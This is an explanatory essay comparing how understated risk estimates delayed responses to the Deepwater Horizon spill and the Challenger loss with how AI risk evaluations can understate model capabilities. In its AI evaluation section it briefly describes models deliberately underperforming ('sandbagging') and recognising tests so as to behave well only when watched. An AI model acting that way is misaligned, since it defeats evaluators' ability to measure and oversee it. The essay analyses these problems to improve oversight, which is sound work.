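# Why institutions respond late to risk estimates that prove too low, and whether AI risk evaluations face the same delay

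## What it means for an estimate to be understated and a response to be late

Governments, companies and public agencies often use estimates of a danger's size, such as the flow of oil from a damaged well or the number of people who carry a virus, to decide when to act. An estimate is understated if later evidence shows that the risk, or a quantity that drives it, was higher than estimated. People who rely on such an estimate may act late or do too little. How much harm understated estimates do is a question raised by the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, the Space Shuttle programme and the early months of Covid-19 in Britain. Since 2024 the same question has come up about artificial intelligence (AI), because developers and governments use tests of AI systems to judge when a system needs stronger safeguards.

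A tenant puts a bucket under a leaking pipe, and the landlord promises to send a plumber once the leak passes ten litres a day. The bucket catches only a quarter of the water, so when the tenant measures three litres a day, the true leak is twelve. The tenant's measurement is an understated estimate. It is also a lower bound, which means it shows that the leak is at least three litres a day but not how much larger it is. The landlord's ten litres is a threshold. In AI, a threshold is a level of capability or risk at which a developer or government has said it will act.

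Suppose the leak is growing. It reaches ten litres a day on Monday, the bucket first collects ten litres on Friday, and the plumber comes the following Tuesday. The response lag is the time between the first evidence that would justify an action and the action itself. If an accurate bucket would have given that evidence on Monday, the response lag is eight days. The first four days are detection lag, the time between the leak crossing the set level and a measurement showing it. The other four are decision lag, the time between that measurement and the action. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (2026), on AI that controls robots, similarly distinguishes "observational" and "institutional" lags, and adds a "distributive" one.

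Both definitions involve some judgement. Without an agreed threshold, people argue afterwards over which warning was enough to act on, and historians have to reconstruct the dates, as the case studies in the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) do. Probabilities are also harder to call understated than quantities such as a flow of oil, which someone can later measure. A forecaster who gave an event a one-in-ten chance was not necessarily wrong if it then happened. Only a run of cases, or a fault in the reasoning behind the figure, can show that one in ten was too low. The opposite error is a false alarm, a warning that led to costly action against a danger that did not materialise or was much smaller than stated.

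### Three failures that look alike afterwards

The rotted cupboard floor is not enough to tell whether a low measurement made the plumber late. The bucket may have missed most of the water. But the tenant may have measured twelve litres correctly and told the landlord only that there was "a bit of damp". Or the tenant may have reported the figure and said it was over the limit, and the landlord did nothing for a week. A bigger bucket would have helped only in the first case.

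Readers can take an estimate to mean a lower risk than was intended. In March 1951 an official US intelligence estimate described a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year as "a serious possibility". Kent recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* that he had helped to approve the phrase and had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff told him that its members had read the estimate closely and taken it to mean much lower odds. When Kent asked his colleagues on the Board of National Estimates what they had meant, their answers ranged from 20–80 to 80–20.

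That spread makes the example less clear-cut. The readers took the risk to be lower than Kent did, but the board's members had no shared figure for them to misread. No attack came in 1951, so events do not show that the readers were too relaxed. Kent did establish that a group can agree on a sentence without agreeing on a risk. His remedy was a chart that tied words to odds ("probable" meant about 75%, give or take 12 points). Some colleagues, whom he called the "poets", resisted it as bogus precision, and he gave up hope of an agreed vocabulary. He conceded to them that many readers take only a general impression from a text, however exact the writer has been.

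When an estimate is sound and clear, institutions may fail to act on it for other reasons. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the science by more than 100 experts, point out that the best AI systems improve markedly from month to month, while a major law typically takes years to draft, negotiate and implement. They add that poor incentives and coordination problems persist even when evidence is available. A company that delays a release for more tests may lose customers to a less careful rival, and a more accurate test does not remove that pressure.

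To tell the failures apart, it helps to ask whether people would have acted differently if they had had the correct number earlier. If every plumber in town is busy until Tuesday, measuring the leak more accurately won't get it repaired sooner. Nobody can rerun history, so the evidence is indirect: whether a rule or plan tied a particular action to a particular number, whether the means to act existed, and, most importantly, what the same people did once they had the correct number. The low figure probably mattered if they changed course within days, and probably didn't if they carried on as before.

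Whether a low estimate seems to have delayed a response also depends on when one looks. In the middle of a crisis, a correct estimate may change nothing because the equipment is missing, but the equipment may be missing because an estimate years earlier was too low. A decision can also help produce the estimate that appears to support it, because an organisation that has already decided to go ahead has a motive to accept a low figure.

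### How people test AI systems for danger

An AI risk evaluation tests whether an AI system can do, or tends to do, things that could cause serious harm. For example, testers might ask a model to find and exploit a software flaw, or measure whether access to a model helps novices with steps towards something harmful. These are proxy tasks, which testers use because they are safer than having a model help build a real weapon and ought to indicate the same ability.

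Three kinds of organisation do most of this work. One is developers, which test their own models. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that in 2025 published or updated plans for managing risks as their models become more capable. The companies use different thresholds, and each judges whether its own systems meet them, according to evidence given to a House of Commons committee and summarised in the Society for Computers & Law's *Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*.

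Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, tests leading AI models before and after their release. It has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. Its US counterpart, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, has about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of AISI's budget, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

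The AI Security Institute (AISI) has no regulatory powers. Developers deal with it voluntarily, as a parliamentary committee stressed in a report covered in ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*. AISI says that its tests are not "government safety certificates" and that it cannot publish all of its results. It says the tests are meant to help governments decide "if, when and how to intervene". The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* adds that results from controlled tests are neither a forecast nor an assessment of real-world risk. Even an accurate AISI result therefore has no effect unless someone else decides to act on it.

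The remaining group is independent testers, the best known of which is METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the most advanced models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that the company, which develops the Claude models, had begun to give a METR team access like that of its own employees, and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of partners but argued that the terms fell short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged. Access affects delay because developers often use more capable models internally than those available to the public, and outsiders cannot begin to measure a model until they are given access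 to it.

A threshold for AI is harder to define than a threshold of ten litres a day. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, gives the example of a model that can help an amateur build a biological weapon in a way that "meaningfully" increases the harm the amateur can do. Before anyone can test for that, someone has to decide how much help is meaningful and which weapons count. Two competent teams could measure the same model accurately and still disagree over whether it had crossed the threshold.

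The result also depends on elicitation, which means using prompts, tools and further training to get a model's best performance in a test. The AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists common techniques. Testers can prompt the model to break a task into parts, give it access to a command line or the internet, take the best of several answers, or run the model inside a scaffold, a program that guides it through repeated steps and revisions. According to the institute, researchers have estimated that such techniques improve performance about as much as using five to twenty times more computing power in training.

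Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, give an example from cybersecurity. On a benchmark called CyberSecEval 2, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of a set of buffer overflow flaws, errors that let an attacker write data outside the memory set aside for it. A project called Naptime then built a better scaffold, and with it the same model exploited 71% of the flaws on a single attempt and 100% when it had several. The first score was low because of the test set-up, so anyone who based a decision on it would have underestimated what the model could do.

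This is why a failed task is weaker evidence than a passed one. Passing shows that a model can do the task, which sets a lower bound on its ability. A model that fails may lack the ability, or it may have lacked the right tool, a good prompt or a second try. It may even have performed below its ability, which researchers have observed in experiments and call "sandbagging". Tests of behaviour have the same asymmetry. If a model does harm when it appears to be unobserved, testers learn that it will do harm in at least some situations, but if it behaves well, it may have recognised the test.

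Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations cannot establish an upper bound on what a system can do. A failure to find a dangerous ability can still be useful evidence about misuse by people because, as they acknowledge, testers need only be better than the attackers at drawing out a model's abilities. If a skilled team cannot draw out the ability from a version of the model with its safety training removed, an amateur with the public version probably cannot either. This inference is weaker for a hostile state with its own experts, and weaker still for a model that acts on its own and uses abilities that no human tester found.

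Tests can also overstate a model's abilities. Bengio and colleagues note that models can use shortcuts to pick correct answers on multiple-choice tests, which inflates their scores. They say governments therefore face an "evidence dilemma", because acting early on weak evidence may lock in a useless or harmful policy, while waiting for strong evidence may leave people unprotected.

### How long a low reading delays the alarm

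For a quantity that grows at a steady rate, a little arithmetic gives the size of the delay. Let the quantity double every D months; D is its doubling time. Let a test show only 1/k of the true value, so that the kitchen bucket has k = 4. Start the clock when the true value reaches the threshold T. After t months the true value is T × 2^(t/D), and the test reads T × 2^(t/D) ÷ k. The reading reaches T when 2^(t/D) equals k, which happens at

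t = D × log₂(k).

The term log₂(k) is the number of doublings that make up a factor of k, and the test has to wait D months for each of them. With D = 4 and k = 4 there are two doublings to wait for, and the detection lag is 8 months. Now add a decision lag of 4 months. With the threshold set at 100:

| Months since the true value reached the threshold | True value | Test reading | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
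| 0 | 100 | 25 | An accurate test would raise the alarm |
| 4 | 200 | 50 | |
| 8 | 400 | 100 | The actual test raises the alarm |
| 12 | 800 | 200 | Action begins |

At the time of action the true value is 8 times the threshold. In general the multiple is k × 2^(L/D), where L is the decision lag. Faster growth shortens the detection lag, because the true value grows by the missing factor of k sooner, but it also means the true value rises further during each month of indecision. The kitchen leak in the earlier example doubled every two days, and after four days of decision lag it had reached 16 times the landlord's limit. If k is less than 1, so that the test reads too high, the logarithm is negative and the alarm comes early, which can cause a false alarm.

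A constant k that everyone knows about does little damage, because people can correct for it. A tenant who knows that the bucket catches a quarter of the water calls the landlord when it holds two and a half litres. Testers in the worked example could also allow for the decision lag and raise the alarm at one eighth of the threshold. AI developers try something similar with a "safety buffer". *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes how they choose test results that should appear while a model is still some distance short of the threshold. They measure that distance in months or in "effective compute", which counts better algorithms as well as more computing power. The buffer also has to cover the gaps between tests, since nobody can run them constantly. In the worked example, it would have to be at least 12 months long.

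Problems arise when k is unknown or changes. Barnett and Thiergart argue that no principled method exists for telling whether testers have found everything a model can do, which would mean that k is unknown. They also doubt that warning signs will reliably appear before the dangerous ability does. Now suppose that k is 4, as before, when the true value crosses the threshold, but then doubles every 8 months, perhaps because models become better at recognising tests. The reading then doubles every 8 months although the true value doubles every 4. The alarm comes 16 months after the crossing, when the true value is 16 times the threshold, and until then progress looks half as fast as it is. A change in the true pace also takes time to notice. In a simulation in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), a doubling of the speed of AI progress was detected about three months after it began.

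The formula also assumes that D stays constant, which is disputed for AI. METR tracks the time horizon of AI models, meaning the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled humans, that a model can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%. It has reported exponential growth in this measure since 2019. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fitted an S-shaped curve to METR's data as of early 2026 and found that the steepest part had already passed. The paper presented this as a sign of how fragile the exponential forecasts are, and said it was not making a rigorous forecast of its own. If growth does slow, each doubling takes longer, so the same k delays the response by more months, but the true value rises less during each month of indecision. If the true value levels off above the threshold but below k times the threshold, the reading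 never reaches the threshold.

The formula does not apply to a quantity that does not grow. Suppose a leak stays at twelve litres a day and the bucket catches only three of them. The daily reading will never reach the ten litres that would prompt action. If the landlord acts anyway and orders a pump to match the reading, it will have a quarter of the capacity needed. The low reading then leads first to a response of the wrong size, and causes delay only if someone has to find out why the floor is still wet and order a bigger pump.

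## The Deepwater Horizon oil spill, 2010: the official flow rate

On 20 April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling the Macondo well for BP in the Gulf of Mexico, killed 11 workers. The rig sank two days later, and oil flowed into the Gulf until 15 July. For a month the US government's official estimate of the flow was 5,000 barrels a day (a barrel is about 159 litres). Its final estimate was about twelve times that. The flow fell only slightly over the course of the spill, so the leak had not grown between the two estimates.

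*The Amount and Fate of the Oil*, a staff draft from the presidential National Oil Spill Commission, gives the fullest account of the official figure. On 23 April Rear Admiral Mary Landry of the Coast Guard, then the senior federal official on the response team, said that no oil was leaking. BP's remotely operated vehicles had looked only around the wellhead and had not yet inspected the riser, the steel pipe that had connected the well to the rig and now lay broken on the seabed. When the vehicles followed the pipe, they found one leak at its broken end and another at a kink near the well. The Coast Guard and BP then announced a flow of up to 1,000 barrels a day. They didn't disclose their data or method, and the number appears to have come from BP without supporting documents.

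| Date in 2010 | Official figure (barrels a day) | Apparent basis |
|---|---|---|
| 23 April | No leak | Inspection of the wellhead only |
| 24 April | Up to 1,000 | BP, no method disclosed |
| 28 April | Up to 5,000 | One-page note by a government scientist |
| 27 May | 12,000–19,000 | Aerial survey, video, oil collected |
| 10 June | 20,000–40,000 | Pooled expert estimates from video |
| 15 June | 35,000–60,000 | The same work plus pressure readings |
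| 2 August | 62,000, falling to 53,000 | Accurate pressure readings and a model of the reservoir |

The August figures are uncertain by about 10% either way and imply a total of 4.9 million barrels. *Review of flow rate estimates of the Deepwater Horizon oil spill* (McNutt, Camilli and colleagues, 2012) compared measurements at the leak with the reservoir model and arrived at 50,000–70,000 barrels a day. BP suggested to the commission's staff that the government had overstated the total by 20 to 50%. Even if BP was right, the true flow was at least five times the figure of 5,000 barrels a day.

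### How a rough warning became the official number

On 26 April a scientist at the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the government's ocean and weather agency, sent Landry's scientific coordinator a one-page note that nobody had asked for. He had judged by eye how fast the plume was leaving the end of the riser. He assumed an opening 40 cm wide, a speed of 15 cm a second, and a mixture that was half oil, with gas and other material making up the rest. His result is easy to rebuild:

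- Area of the opening: π × (0.20 m)² ≈ 0.126 m²
- Total flow: 0.126 m² × 0.15 m/s ≈ 0.019 m³ a second, or about 10,200 barrels a day
- Oil at half the total: about 5,100 barrels a day

The estimate is proportional to the speed, which the scientist put between 7 and 30 cm a second. He used 15 without explaining why. The same calculation gives 2,400 barrels of oil a day at 7 cm a second and 10,200 at 30. He also left out the leak at the kink.

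A later measurement shows roughly where the error lay. On 31 May a team from the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution found 40,700 barrels of oil a day coming from the end of the riser and 18,500 from the kink. If the two leaks had not changed much in five weeks, leaving out the kink explains about a third of the shortfall. Most of the rest came from the scientist's estimate of the plume's speed, which was too low. The plume would have had to move at nearly 1.4 metres a second, more than four times the top of his range, to carry the flow that Woods Hole measured from the riser through a 40 cm opening. His guess about the share of oil was slightly too high (Woods Hole measured 43.7%), which raised his estimate.

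The National Oil Spill Commission's staff did not blame him. He had called the figure "very rough", had told the coordinator that the flow might exceed 10,000 barrels a day, and wanted to warn officials that 1,000 was several times too low. On 28 April Landry told reporters that NOAA experts believed the output "could be as much as 5,000 barrels". Her statement presented a value from the middle of a wide range as a maximum, and the public did not hear about the range.

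The warning may still have prompted a stronger response. President Obama made his first public statement on the spill the next day, and the Secretary of Homeland Security declared it a Spill of National Significance, which allowed the government to appoint a national commander. The staff recorded these events without claiming that the new estimate caused them. But the government kept that estimate for a month and did not set up a group to produce a better one until 19 May.

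### What outsiders could measure

The first outside estimate came on 27 April, when the official figure was still 1,000 barrels a day. John Amos, founder of the website SkyTruth, measured the area of the slick on public satellite images and multiplied it by the thickness of the oil. If the oil was one micron (a thousandth of a millimetre) thick everywhere, which he took to be the thinnest visible layer, the well was leaking 5,000 barrels a day. BP had said that 3% of the slick was 100 microns thick, which raises the average to almost 4 microns and the estimate to 20,000. On 1 May Ian MacDonald, an oceanographer at Florida State University, estimated the flow at 26,500 using a Coast Guard map of the slick's colours and the Bonn Convention, an established protocol for converting colour into thickness.

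Both men estimated how much oil lay on the surface and divided it by the number of days since the leak began. They left out oil that had burned, evaporated or stayed underwater, so their method tended to give low estimates, and experts consider it unreliable for large spills. The NOAA scientist had tried a similar calculation as a side check and called it "highly unreliable". He appears to have assumed, without explanation, that 99% of the slick was a tenth of a micron thick.

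Better evidence required pictures of the leak itself, and BP had them. On 12 May it released a 30-second video of oil leaving the end of the riser. Within a day at least three scientists had used it to estimate the flow:

- Steven Wereley, a mechanical engineer at Purdue University, used a program that picks out shapes in the plume, like the billows of a cloud, and tracks how far they move across the screen. With the scale of the picture, this gives a speed and then a volume: about 72,000 barrels a day of oil and gas together, give or take 20%.
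- Timothy Crone, a marine geophysicist at Columbia University, compared changes in brightness at two points along the plume. The time a pattern takes to travel from one to the other gives the speed. He estimated 50,000 to 100,000 barrels a day of oil and gas.
- Eugene Chiang, an astrophysicist at Berkeley, worked out the speed from the angle of the flow and the rate at which oil rises through sea water, and put the total at 20,000 to 100,000.

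If half of the mixture was oil, the three estimates become 36,000, 25,000 to 50,000, and 10,000 to 50,000 barrels of oil a day, still excluding the leak at the kink. BP told National Public Radio that nobody could estimate the flow accurately. Five days later BP released video of the kink, and on 19 May Wereley told Congress that the two leaks together were producing about 50,000 barrels of oil a day.

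The NOAA scientist and these three had judged the same leak from the way it moved. Wereley and Crone had established methods for doing so, and Crone had published his in a peer-reviewed paper in 2008, but they could not use them on the leak until BP released the video. Withholding data keeps a low estimate in place because the people best able to correct it cannot start work, and the owner of the data can dismiss cruder estimates as guesswork. BP also had a financial interest in the flow estimate, much as AI developers have in the data they hold on their own models. BP's liability under the Clean Water Act depended on the volume spilled, and the commission's staff thought this gave the government particular reason to seek an independent estimate, according to Facing South's *Oil spill commission hits feds on flow rate, dispersant* (2010).

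BP also passed up a chance to measure the flow early. On 1 May it asked the Woods Hole team to examine the well's failed safety valves, a job that would have included measuring the flow, but then cancelled the work, saying, perhaps truthfully, that it needed to concentrate on a containment dome. As a result, the team did not measure the flow until 31 May, using acoustic instruments on a remotely operated vehicle. A successful measurement in early May could have given the government something close to its final figure about four weeks sooner.

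### A minimum presented as a best estimate

The government's new Flow Rate Technical Group included Wereley and other outside experts, but its first estimate was still too low. On 27 May it announced 12,000 to 19,000 barrels a day, the only range consistent with all three of its methods, which the Department of the Interior's *Flow Rate Group Provides Preliminary Best Estimate Of Oil Flowing* (2010) describes. One team used aerial images to estimate how much oil lay on the surface and allowed for what had burned, evaporated or been removed. A second analysed video and gave a lower bound of 12,000 to 25,000 barrels a day. The third added the oil visibly escaping to the 8,000 barrels a day that BP was drawing off through a tube in the riser, and estimated a total of at least 11,000.

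Two of the three results were minimums, and the aerial survey could not detect oil that never surfaced. McNutt and colleagues later concluded that just over 2 million barrels had remained in the deep sea. The overlap between these results was therefore weak evidence about the true flow and should not have been called a "best estimate".

Several members of the video team had also calculated maximums, some above 50,000 barrels a day. The group did not publish these, saying that "unknown unknowns" made an upper bound unreliable. The Flow Rate Technical Group's *FRTG Summary Preliminary Report* describes real difficulties, such as poorly lit footage from vehicles that were busy with other work and an uncertain ratio of gas to liquid. But the group could have published the maximums with a warning that they were unreliable. PEER, a whistleblowers' organisation, later alleged that three of the team's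 13 experts had put the leak at 50,000 to 60,000 barrels a day and that the team's leader had kept this disagreement from decision makers.

The first official range to include the true flow came on 15 June. Its upper end, 60,000 barrels a day, came from a team under the Energy Secretary, Steven Chu, which used a pressure gauge in a loose cap over the well. The commission's staff at first attributed that figure's accuracy to the gauge, but reported a month later that the gauge had probably been faulty, so the figure may have been accurate partly by luck. The Department of the Interior's *Scientific Teams Complete Peer-Reviewed Assessment of Oil Flow Rate Methodologies* (2011) judged the Woods Hole acoustic method the most accurate and video quicker. It attributed the low early results from video to poor footage and an incomplete understanding of the flow's geometry.

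### Would the right number have changed the response?

In September 2010, the commission asked Thad Allen, the Coast Guard admiral who commanded the national response, whether the poor initial flow estimates had affected it. Raloff's *Poor initial Gulf spill numbers did 'not impact' response* reports his reply: "The answer is no." He and other responders said they had planned for a worst case and ignored the official flow rate.

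The documents largely support the responders' claim that the low flow estimates did not harm the clean-up at the surface. By 23 April the Coast Guard and NOAA had a worst-case figure of 64,000 to 110,000 barrels a day, which appeared in a Coast Guard situation report and on a whiteboard in NOAA's Seattle office. Nobody has established how they arrived at this figure, but it was the right order of magnitude. In early May BP gave a worst case of 60,000. The National Oil Spill Commission's staff, who were still checking the responders' claims, said in October that they could not conclude that the low figures had harmed the clean-up. *Policy Brief*, a 2013 student paper by Ezeozue, Maouyo and colleagues, disagrees. It says the Coast Guard based its use of dispersants, chemicals that break up oil, on the official estimate of 5,000 barrels a day and at first used too little. The paper is a secondary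 account, but it is a reason not to extend the responders' claim to every part of the clean-up.

BP's engineers in Houston led the effort to stop the well. They needed to know the actual flow rate, because a procedure that works against a weak flow can fail against a strong one. The National Oil Spill Commission's staff examined the engineers' attempts in another draft paper, *Stopping the Spill*, and concluded in November 2010 that low flow estimates appeared to have impeded the planning.

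After efforts to close the safety valves, BP's first major attempt to contain the oil was a 98-ton containment dome. On 7 May it tried to place the dome over the larger leak and pipe the oil to a ship, but methane from the well met cold sea water and formed an icy slush that blocked the opening. Government officials told the staff that the slush formed so quickly partly because the flow was so large. BP had predicted that the dome would capture 85% of the oil, although the ship could process only 15,000 barrels a day. Doug Suttles, a senior BP executive, said that nobody at the company then believed the flow exceeded 14,000 barrels a day. That is hard to reconcile with the mid-range estimate of 40,000 that BP gave Congress at a briefing on 4 May, unless that figure was for what the flow might become if the equipment deteriorated further.

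A correct estimate of the flow rate would probably have changed little besides the forecast for the dome. BP executives said no other collection ship was available, no other device was ready, and trying the dome did not risk making the leak worse.

The low figure mattered more for the "top kill" of 26 to 28 May, in which BP pumped heavy drilling mud into the top of the well to force the oil back down. BP's vice president of engineering recalled that, according to the company's modelling, the procedure was unlikely to succeed if the flow exceeded 15,000 barrels a day. Engineers at the national laboratories had modelled it using the official figure of 5,000. BP pumped mud at up to 80 barrels a minute over three days, but the top kill failed. One contractor told the commission's staff that the flow rate was irrelevant to the top kill's chances, but the staff found nobody else who thought so.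 An analysis from Louisiana State University, cited in Bud's Offshore Energy's *Macondo still matters to be resolved* (2021), attributes the failure to too little pressure from the mud at the rate and weight BP used.

The video estimates had appeared 13 days before the top kill began, so most of this delay was decision lag. A senior official recalled that on the first day a BP engineer told him the top kill would not work if the flow exceeded 13,000 barrels a day. The official replied that the government was about to publish a lower bound of 12,000 to 25,000. The engineer said there might be some margin above 13,000, and the work went ahead. He could make that argument about a flow of 12,000 but hardly about 50,000, the figure Wereley had given Congress a week earlier and some of the group's own experts had reached.

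BP then misread the failure, telling the government that the mud had most likely escaped sideways through damaged pressure-relief disks in the well's casing. If so, closing the well from above could drive oil into the surrounding rock and up through the seabed, where containing it would be nearly impossible. BP and the government therefore dropped plans to close the well and turned to collecting the oil. Several government scientists later thought it more likely that the flow had been strong enough to push the mud back out.

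How long this delayed the closing of the well is uncertain. BP had discussed a tightly sealed cap within a week of the explosion, but serious planning for the one that finally closed the well began only in mid-June. A correct reading of the top kill might have brought that planning forward by about two weeks, when the well was releasing roughly 400,000 barrels a week, less whatever BP collected. The engineers would still have had to build the cap and check that the leaning equipment on the seabed could bear its weight. Even a better flow estimate could not have given them a tested cap in April. The industry had not prepared for a blowout, although it had a high enough estimate of how large one could be. BP's permit documents contained a worst-case flow of 162,000 barrels a day, but its exploration plan named only one way to stop a blowout, a relief well, which Suttles expected to take about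 100 days.

In July a good flow estimate did affect a decision. When BP closed the new cap on the 15th, the pressure in the well rose to about 6,600 pounds per square inch instead of the expected 7,500 or more. Chu's advisers took this as a sign that oil was leaking into the rock and agreed that BP should reopen the well. Overnight Paul Hsieh of the US Geological Survey built a model using a flow of 55,000 barrels a day. It showed that the well had lost enough oil to explain the low pressure without a significant leak. At 5,000 barrels a day, the loss would have been about a tenth as large and could hardly have explained the low pressure. BP also argued for keeping the well shut. The cap stayed closed, though participants disagree about whose presentation carried more weight.

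### The loss of public trust

Officials kept assuring the public that they were planning for a worst case, but according to the National Oil Spill Commission's staff, they did not say what that worst case was. The staff heard that the White House budget office had refused a request from NOAA, made in late April or early May, to publish its worst-case models. The heads of both agencies objected to this account, pointing out that Allen and the Interior Secretary had said publicly in early May that the flow could exceed 100,000 barrels a day (Winerman, 2010, *Government Underestimated, Underreported Oil Spill Size*). The official estimate nevertheless remained 5,000 barrels a day, and each later revision confirmed that critics had been right to doubt it.

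The government damaged its credibility again in August, when Carol Browner, the White House energy adviser, said on television that more than three-quarters of the oil was "gone". Her figure included oil that had dissolved or dispersed in the water, some of which was still there. The commission's staff argued that when people stop believing official figures, they may also stop believing that beaches and seafood are safe, and local officials become harder to work with. The staff did not try to measure how often either had happened.

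## The Space Shuttle, 1981–1986: an agency rates its own risk

The Space Shuttle was a partly reusable spacecraft that NASA, the US space agency, flew 135 times between 1981 and 2011. On 28 January 1986 the shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds into the programme's 25th flight, killing all seven people on board. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident traced the loss to a joint in one of the two booster rockets, where seals meant to hold back hot gas had failed. NASA could get data on the seals from its own engineers and its contractor, whereas officials in the Gulf oil spill depended on BP for the data they needed to correct their estimate. NASA also rated the risk of its own flights, as AI developers now rate the risk of their own models.

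### Two estimates a thousand times apart

*Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, the physicist Richard Feynman's appendix to the Commission's report, compared estimates of the chance that a flight would end with the loss of the shuttle and its crew. Working engineers put it at roughly 1 in 100 and managers at 1 in 100,000. If NASA launched a shuttle every day, it would expect to lose one about every 100 days by the engineers' estimate and one every 274 years by the managers' (Feynman rounded this to 300).

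The higher estimates came partly from counting failures. Louis Ullian, the range safety officer, found that 121 of nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights had failed, or about 1 in 24. Many of these were early flights of new designs, so Feynman thought 1 in 50 more reasonable for a mature rocket. He thought NASA might get the rate slightly below 1 in 100 with special care over parts and inspection. But each shuttle had two boosters, so even a failure rate of 1 in 100 per booster meant about 1 in 50 per flight.

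Managers argued that this record did not apply. In a safety analysis of February 1985, NASA officials wrote that because the shuttle carried people, its probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". They preferred "engineering judgment" to numerical probabilities. Feynman could not tell whether they meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be. He also asked why, if the figure came from engineering judgement, it was so far from the engineers' own. He suggested that managers either exaggerated the figure to secure funding or believed it and had hardly communicated with their engineers. IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989) quotes Will Willoughby, a former head of reliability at NASA, who also distrusted such calculations: "Statistics don't count for anything".

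The engineers also disagreed among themselves. The manufacturer's engineers estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that the shuttle's main engines would fail, engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center estimated 1 in 300, and an independent consultant estimated 1 or 2 in 100. Managers again said 1 in 100,000. Feynman made his own rough estimate. The engines had run for about 250,000 seconds and failed seriously some 16 times, with only three of those failures in the second half of that time. He guessed that the next 250,000 seconds would bring at least one surprise. Each engine ran for about 500 seconds per mission, so his guess implied at least one surprise per 500 missions for each engine, not counting faults that engineers knew about but had not fixed.

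The 24 safe flights before Challenger's last were too few to show whether the engineers or the managers were right about the risk. If it was 1 in 100, as the engineers estimated, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row was 0.99²⁴, or 79%. If it was 1 in 100,000, as the managers estimated, the chance was almost 100%. The safe flights were only about 1.3 times as likely on the managers' figure as on the engineers'. Near failures were better evidence, because a vehicle with a fairly high risk of disaster usually shows signs of trouble first. Feynman pointed out that the shuttle had shown such signs.

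### The seals, flight by flight

Each booster consisted of steel cases stacked end to end. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint. The second was a backup for the first, and putty was supposed to protect both from the hot gas. Morton Thiokol, the contractor that built the boosters, expected the metal parts of the joint to press together at ignition. A test in 1977 showed them bending apart, which loosened the rings just when they had to seal.

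Thiokol's engineers doubted that this would cause serious problems, but engineers at Marshall, which managed the boosters for NASA, disagreed. One of them, Leon Ray, reported in October 1977 that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable" and recommended a redesign. In a January 1978 memo, which his branch chief signed, he warned of "catastrophic failure". The Presidential Commission found no reply to that memo or to a second one written a year later.

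In November 1980 NASA classified the joint as "Criticality 1R", a category for parts that had a backup but whose total failure could kill the crew. According to the same entry, nobody knew whether the second ring would seal if the first failed after pressure had built up. After more tests, Marshall's managers accepted in 1982 that the second ring was not a reliable backup and moved the joint to "Criticality 1". NASA's rules required most of the shuttle's systems to survive a single failure, so the joint now needed a waiver. L. Michael Weeks, a senior official, signed one on 28 March 1983, a week before the next launch. Two other officials indicated in interviews that NASA had approved the waiver so that the flight could go ahead, but Weeks denied this and said the booster had seemed "one of the least worrisome things we had in the program".

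The change of category had little effect on what people believed. Several managers still assumed the second ring would work except in the worst cases, and some documents at Marshall and Thiokol still listed the joint as 1R long afterwards. Waivers were also routine for shuttle flights. The National Academies explained that every item on NASA's critical list needed one, with a written reason for keeping the part.

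The shuttle flew 24 times before Challenger's last flight, and crews recovered the boosters from the sea after every flight except the fourth. On seven of those 23 flights, inspectors found damage or signs of overheating in the field joints, which connected the segments of each booster's case.

| Flight | Launch | Joint temperature | Condition of the field-joint rings |
|---|---|---|---|
| STS-2 | November 1981 | 70°F | One first ring eroded |
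| 41-B | February 1984 | 57°F | One first ring eroded |
| 41-C | April 1984 | 63°F | Signs of heat on one first ring |
| 41-D | August 1984 | 70°F | One first ring eroded |
| 51-C | January 1985 | 53°F | Two first rings eroded, gas past both, heat on one second ring |
| 61-A | October 1985 | 75°F | Gas past two first rings |
| 61-C | January 1986 | 58°F | One first ring eroded |

The erosion on STS-2 was 0.053 inches deep, the worst ever found on a primary O-ring in a field joint. Marshall did not enter it in its problem-tracking system, and nobody reported it at the top-level review before the next flight.

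After 41-B, officials recorded the damage and explained why it was acceptable. Thiokol had calculated that a jet of hot gas could erode a ring by at most 0.090 inches, and in a laboratory test a ring with 0.095 inches of simulated erosion still held its seal, a margin of about 5%. Marshall wrote in the tracking system that the problem was "not a constraint to future launches", and the top-level review agreed. Feynman examined a mathematical model that officials used to predict erosion and found that some of the measurements it was based on were twice what it predicted. If the 0.090 figure came from a similar model, its uncertainty was far larger than the margin.

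Officials inferred another safety margin from the damage to 51-C. Gas had eroded a ring to a depth of one-third of its radius, while in an experiment a ring had failed only when someone cut it a full radius deep. Officials called this "a safety factor of three". But the rings were not designed to erode at all, and Feynman objected that a safety factor is spare strength in a structure that carries its expected load without damage. If a beam in a new bridge cracks a third of the way through under that load, the bridge has no safety factor, even though it is still standing.

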